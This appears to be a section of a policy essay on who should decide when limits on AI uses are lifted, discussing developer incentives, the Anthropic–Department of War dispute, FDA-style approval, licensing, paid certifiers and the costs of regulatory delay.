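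### Lifting one's own limits, and keeping them

Developers know more than anyone about where their models fail, but they also earn more when customers use the models more. If a developer drops its review rule for tax returns, it gains customers who were put off by the cost of a reviewer, while the clients bear most of the harm from mistakes. This can affect the decision even when everyone acts in good faith, because when a test result has two reasonable readings, the sales team will argue only for the one that favors lifting the limit.

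Developers can also gain by keeping a limit that is no longer needed. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its rule that tailored legal and medical advice requires the involvement of a licensed professional. Some lawyers took this for a ban, but Bloomberg Government reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked and that OpenAI said the model's behaviour hadn't changed. A legal ethics lawyer told the outlet that the wording makes malpractice claims harder, because they require some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Another lawyer said that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms, and that people who represent themselves in court would suffer most because they would keep using ChatGPT anyway.

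A limit of this kind protects the developer without protecting the user. It also gives the developer a reason not to find out whether the limit is still necessary. If OpenAI published a study showing that ChatGPT handled simple tenancy disputes as well as a lawyer, the company would find it harder to argue that users should have known not to rely on ChatGPT.

American device law reduces this problem by rewarding companies that go through the strictest review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device maker from many state lawsuits over the safety of the approved design. Legislators could offer AI developers similar protection if they lift a limit based on independently checked evidence. But Riegel's family got nothing, so the protection should come with a duty to compensate people who are harmed. The tax company could pay for every serious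 error without a lawsuit and, in return, face no further claims over it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows what can happen when a supplier and a customer disagree about who judges reliability. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It objected to the weapons use largely because it thought the model too unreliable, and to the surveillance mainly on principle.

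Anthropic and the department each knew things the other didn't. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it had no technical way to enforce its limits once Claude was on the department's systems. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before approving it for operations, partly by comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic didn't run or supervise those tests.

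On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but he gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose the ban on contractors.

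Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this first designation concerns adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, and she saw no reason to suspect sabotage from a company that had argued openly about contract terms. The day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

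The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the second designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations.

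The two rulings concern different laws, so both are in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

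Anthropic and the department meant different things by "unreliable". Anthropic worried that Claude might select the wrong target, while the department worried that Claude might not work when a commander needed it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing one judge in the later majority called the model "still unpredictable" and the other called it a "fundamental black box". Those descriptions support keeping Claude away from autonomous weapons, as Anthropic wanted, at least as strongly as they support excluding Anthropic. Neither court decided, or had to decide, whether Claude was fit for such weapons.

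The best argument for letting the customer decide is democratic. AFPI, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, objects to a company "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" and says that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. That argument is persuasive about whether to fight and which weapons to accept, but an election gives officials no special knowledge of how often a model mistakes civilians for soldiers.

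The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, also complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A phone call may be quick enough for a patient who needs an experimental drug, but not for an officer under missile attack. A supplier and a military customer would therefore have to agree on any exceptions in advance.

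Judge Lin pointed out that nobody disputed the department's freedom to choose another supplier. That seems the right starting point. A company may refuse to sell its model for a use it considers unfit, much as a drug company may decline to seek approval for a particular use, and the customer may buy elsewhere. This arrangement stops working if the customer punishes the refusal. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position would have good reason to stop documenting what its model can't do.

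Even when it works, this arrangement doesn't establish whether the model is good enough, and the department can buy from a less cautious company. The department has an office for such questions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to get an independent view of whether new weapons work. The office could test Claude and its rivals on specified missions and share the results with the suppliers, the department and Congress. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, which makes such tests less likely.

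### An FDA for AI

Several authors have proposed a regulator for advanced AI modelled on the FDA or on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the steps in detail. A company would need permission before training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could lawfully deploy it.

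*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. But the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, after letting Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and 346 people died in two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019. A regulator that depends on a company's experts can miss the same problems they miss, and an AI regulator would have trouble hiring enough experts of its own.

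In *Safe before sale*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop (2023) focused more on what happens between approvals. They wanted developers to be responsible for proving that a model is safe, and auditors to have extensive access to developers' information throughout the model's life. They also suggested that industry fees help fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the FDA.

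Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell list several reasons approval regulation fits the most advanced models badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can put a sensible probability on some of the worst harms. Harm may also spread well beyond the user, and several companies may share in building and deploying a model. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from lighter rules and better tests.

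Their doubts apply much less to a single use. The tax product is a specific configuration, and its worst likely errors are wrong refunds and penalties, which mostly fall on the client. The tax company can take responsibility for the whole product. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements as one of the main difficulties. That is daunting for a model that can do almost anything, but manageable for a tax return based on two kinds of form. An FDA for AI uses would be easier to build than an FDA for AI models, though it would do little about the catastrophic risks that worry Salvador most.

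Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that even the FDA's approach doesn't suit AI. About 96% of the AI devices it has authorised came through the 510(k) route, by resembling an older product. Kim traces the problem to the late 1980s, when the FDA began treating medical software as a device. In 1986 the law scholar Vincent Brannigan had told Congress that officials seemed to think of software as "some kind of new bedpan". Kim argues that the device category fits machine-learned models even less well than other software, because they consist of statistical relationships rather than instructions somebody wrote. He considers three remedies: improving the device rules, regulating medical AI as a drug, and setting up a new centre for it.

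The argument about definitions isn't very strong on its own, since a model isn't a drug either. The argument about evidence is better. Two programs that look for the same tumour may have learned from different patients and therefore miss different tumours, so their similarity on paper is weak evidence that the second one works. Drugs are a closer parallel, because doctors relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work. But the drug rules would normally require a controlled trial for each indication, which would often be too slow for AI. Requiring direct evidence of performance within the device rules would fix most of what Kim complains about sooner than the drug rules would.

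### Licensing AI like a doctor

Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested a different model for clinical AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They argued that a system that can take a history, suggest a diagnosis and choose a treatment no longer fits the idea of a device with one intended use, and that it might need a licence, as a doctor does. It would have to pass examinations, practise under supervision within a defined scope and face discipline if it performed badly.

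Licensing AI systems the way we license doctors would avoid writing a separate indication for every disease. Licensing works for doctors partly because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can manage a complicated case of heart failure can almost certainly work out a child's dose of paracetamol. AI systems are more uneven. A model may do very well on rare diseases and then fail at something a medical student would get right, so its answers to a few hundred exam questions are a weaker guide to how it would answer others. A licence for AI would therefore need a narrower scope than a doctor's, which would bring it closer to a list of indications.

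Discipline would also work differently. Suspending a careless doctor affects a few thousand patients at most, but suspending a widely used model could close clinics across the country on the same day, so a state board would hesitate to do it. After each update, the board would have to decide whether the new version is the same practitioner.

Boards also have interests of their own. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board isn't automatically exempt from competition law. Doctors who decide whether software may do part of their job would need supervision by someone who isn't a doctor.

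### Certifiers paid by the companies they check

Independent certifiers can hire specialists faster than a government can, and several of them can work at once. Their weakness is that the company they certify usually chooses and pays them. In Europe, private bodies certify most medical devices that pose any significant risk. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, kept approving the quality system of the French company PIP while PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, but it had also relied heavily on visits that PIP knew about in advance.

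An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI companies could similarly pay into a fund that assigns their certifiers, and a regulator could retest a sample of the products.

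### Permitting a harmful use and delaying a good one

Whoever decides when to lift a limit can act too early or too late, and the harm from acting too early is easier to see. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and can sue. If it delays a good one, the patients who die without it rarely know that it might have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait.

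Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much harm strict drug approval does. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the effectiveness requirement of 1962 had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half without making the remaining ones noticeably better. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had happened in other countries too. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain because it had damaged patients' eyes and, in some cases, their intestines. The American delay might have led to thousands of deaths, but it also spared Americans those injuries.

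In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved well over 100,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers seems to have been a clear improvement, but setting a deadline without enough reviewers mostly replaces one mistake, delaying good drugs, with another, approving unsafe ones.

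How long to wait should depend on what is at stake. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept to do patients the most good overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that it should accept a chance of more than 20%, rather than its usual 2.5%. They also found that it should be stricter than it is now for some milder diseases.

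For tax, the same calculation counts against keeping a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer adds $50 to the price of a return and catches every serious error, each of which would cost the client $2,000. At the permitted rate of 1 serious error in 1,000 returns, the average client pays $50 to avoid an expected loss of $2. Even if the system is ten times worse than that, the expected loss is only $20. Clients may still reasonably prefer paying $50 to a small chance of losing $2,000, but a guarantee from the company would protect them for much less. A gatekeeper that counts only errors would keep the reviewer, because it would see the few hundred clients with wrong returns each month but not the 30,000 who had paid for a check they barely needed. The argument doesn't extend to uses such as insulin dosing, where an error can be fatal and no guarantee could make up for it.

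### Reviews that take longer than a model lasts

If a developer replaces its model every five months, a ten-month review like the FDA's for a new drug indication ends with approval of a model that is two generations old.

How much that matters depends on what people use in the meantime. When the tax company is waiting to replace a model that already has permission, clients still get a decent service. In the earlier update example, about 120 of 30,000 clients would miss out on a correct return for each month of waiting. When a use has no permission, clients go without the whole benefit until the review ends. A regulator short of staff should therefore review new uses before updates, unless an update fixes something dangerous.

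Much of the waiting is avoidable. *Certified Safe* has the regulator write its requirements while the model is still in training, so that it only has to check the results at the end. For tax returns, the certifier could agree on the pass marks and collect the test cases before the supplier releases anything. Fifteen preparers could then check 6,000 returns in a month, and the certifier could publish its decision a week later. That won't work for outcomes that take time to appear, such as whether a therapy chatbot prevents relapses over a year. For such a use, the developer may have to keep one version in service for longer than it would like.

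For the tax company, a public body could sensibly set the acceptable rate of serious errors, since doing so means judging whose losses matter. A randomly assigned certifier would run the test, and the public body would repeat part of it and publish the result. The model's developer would have to disclose the failures it knows about and could still refuse to supply the product. For a use that could kill people, the public body should make the final decision itself.

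The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, already does a small part of this. Tax software has to pass IRS test cases before it can file returns electronically, but these tests mainly check that returns arrive in the right format and add up. The IRS might need a new law to go further. In 2011 it began requiring paid preparers to pass an exam, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never given the IRS that power.
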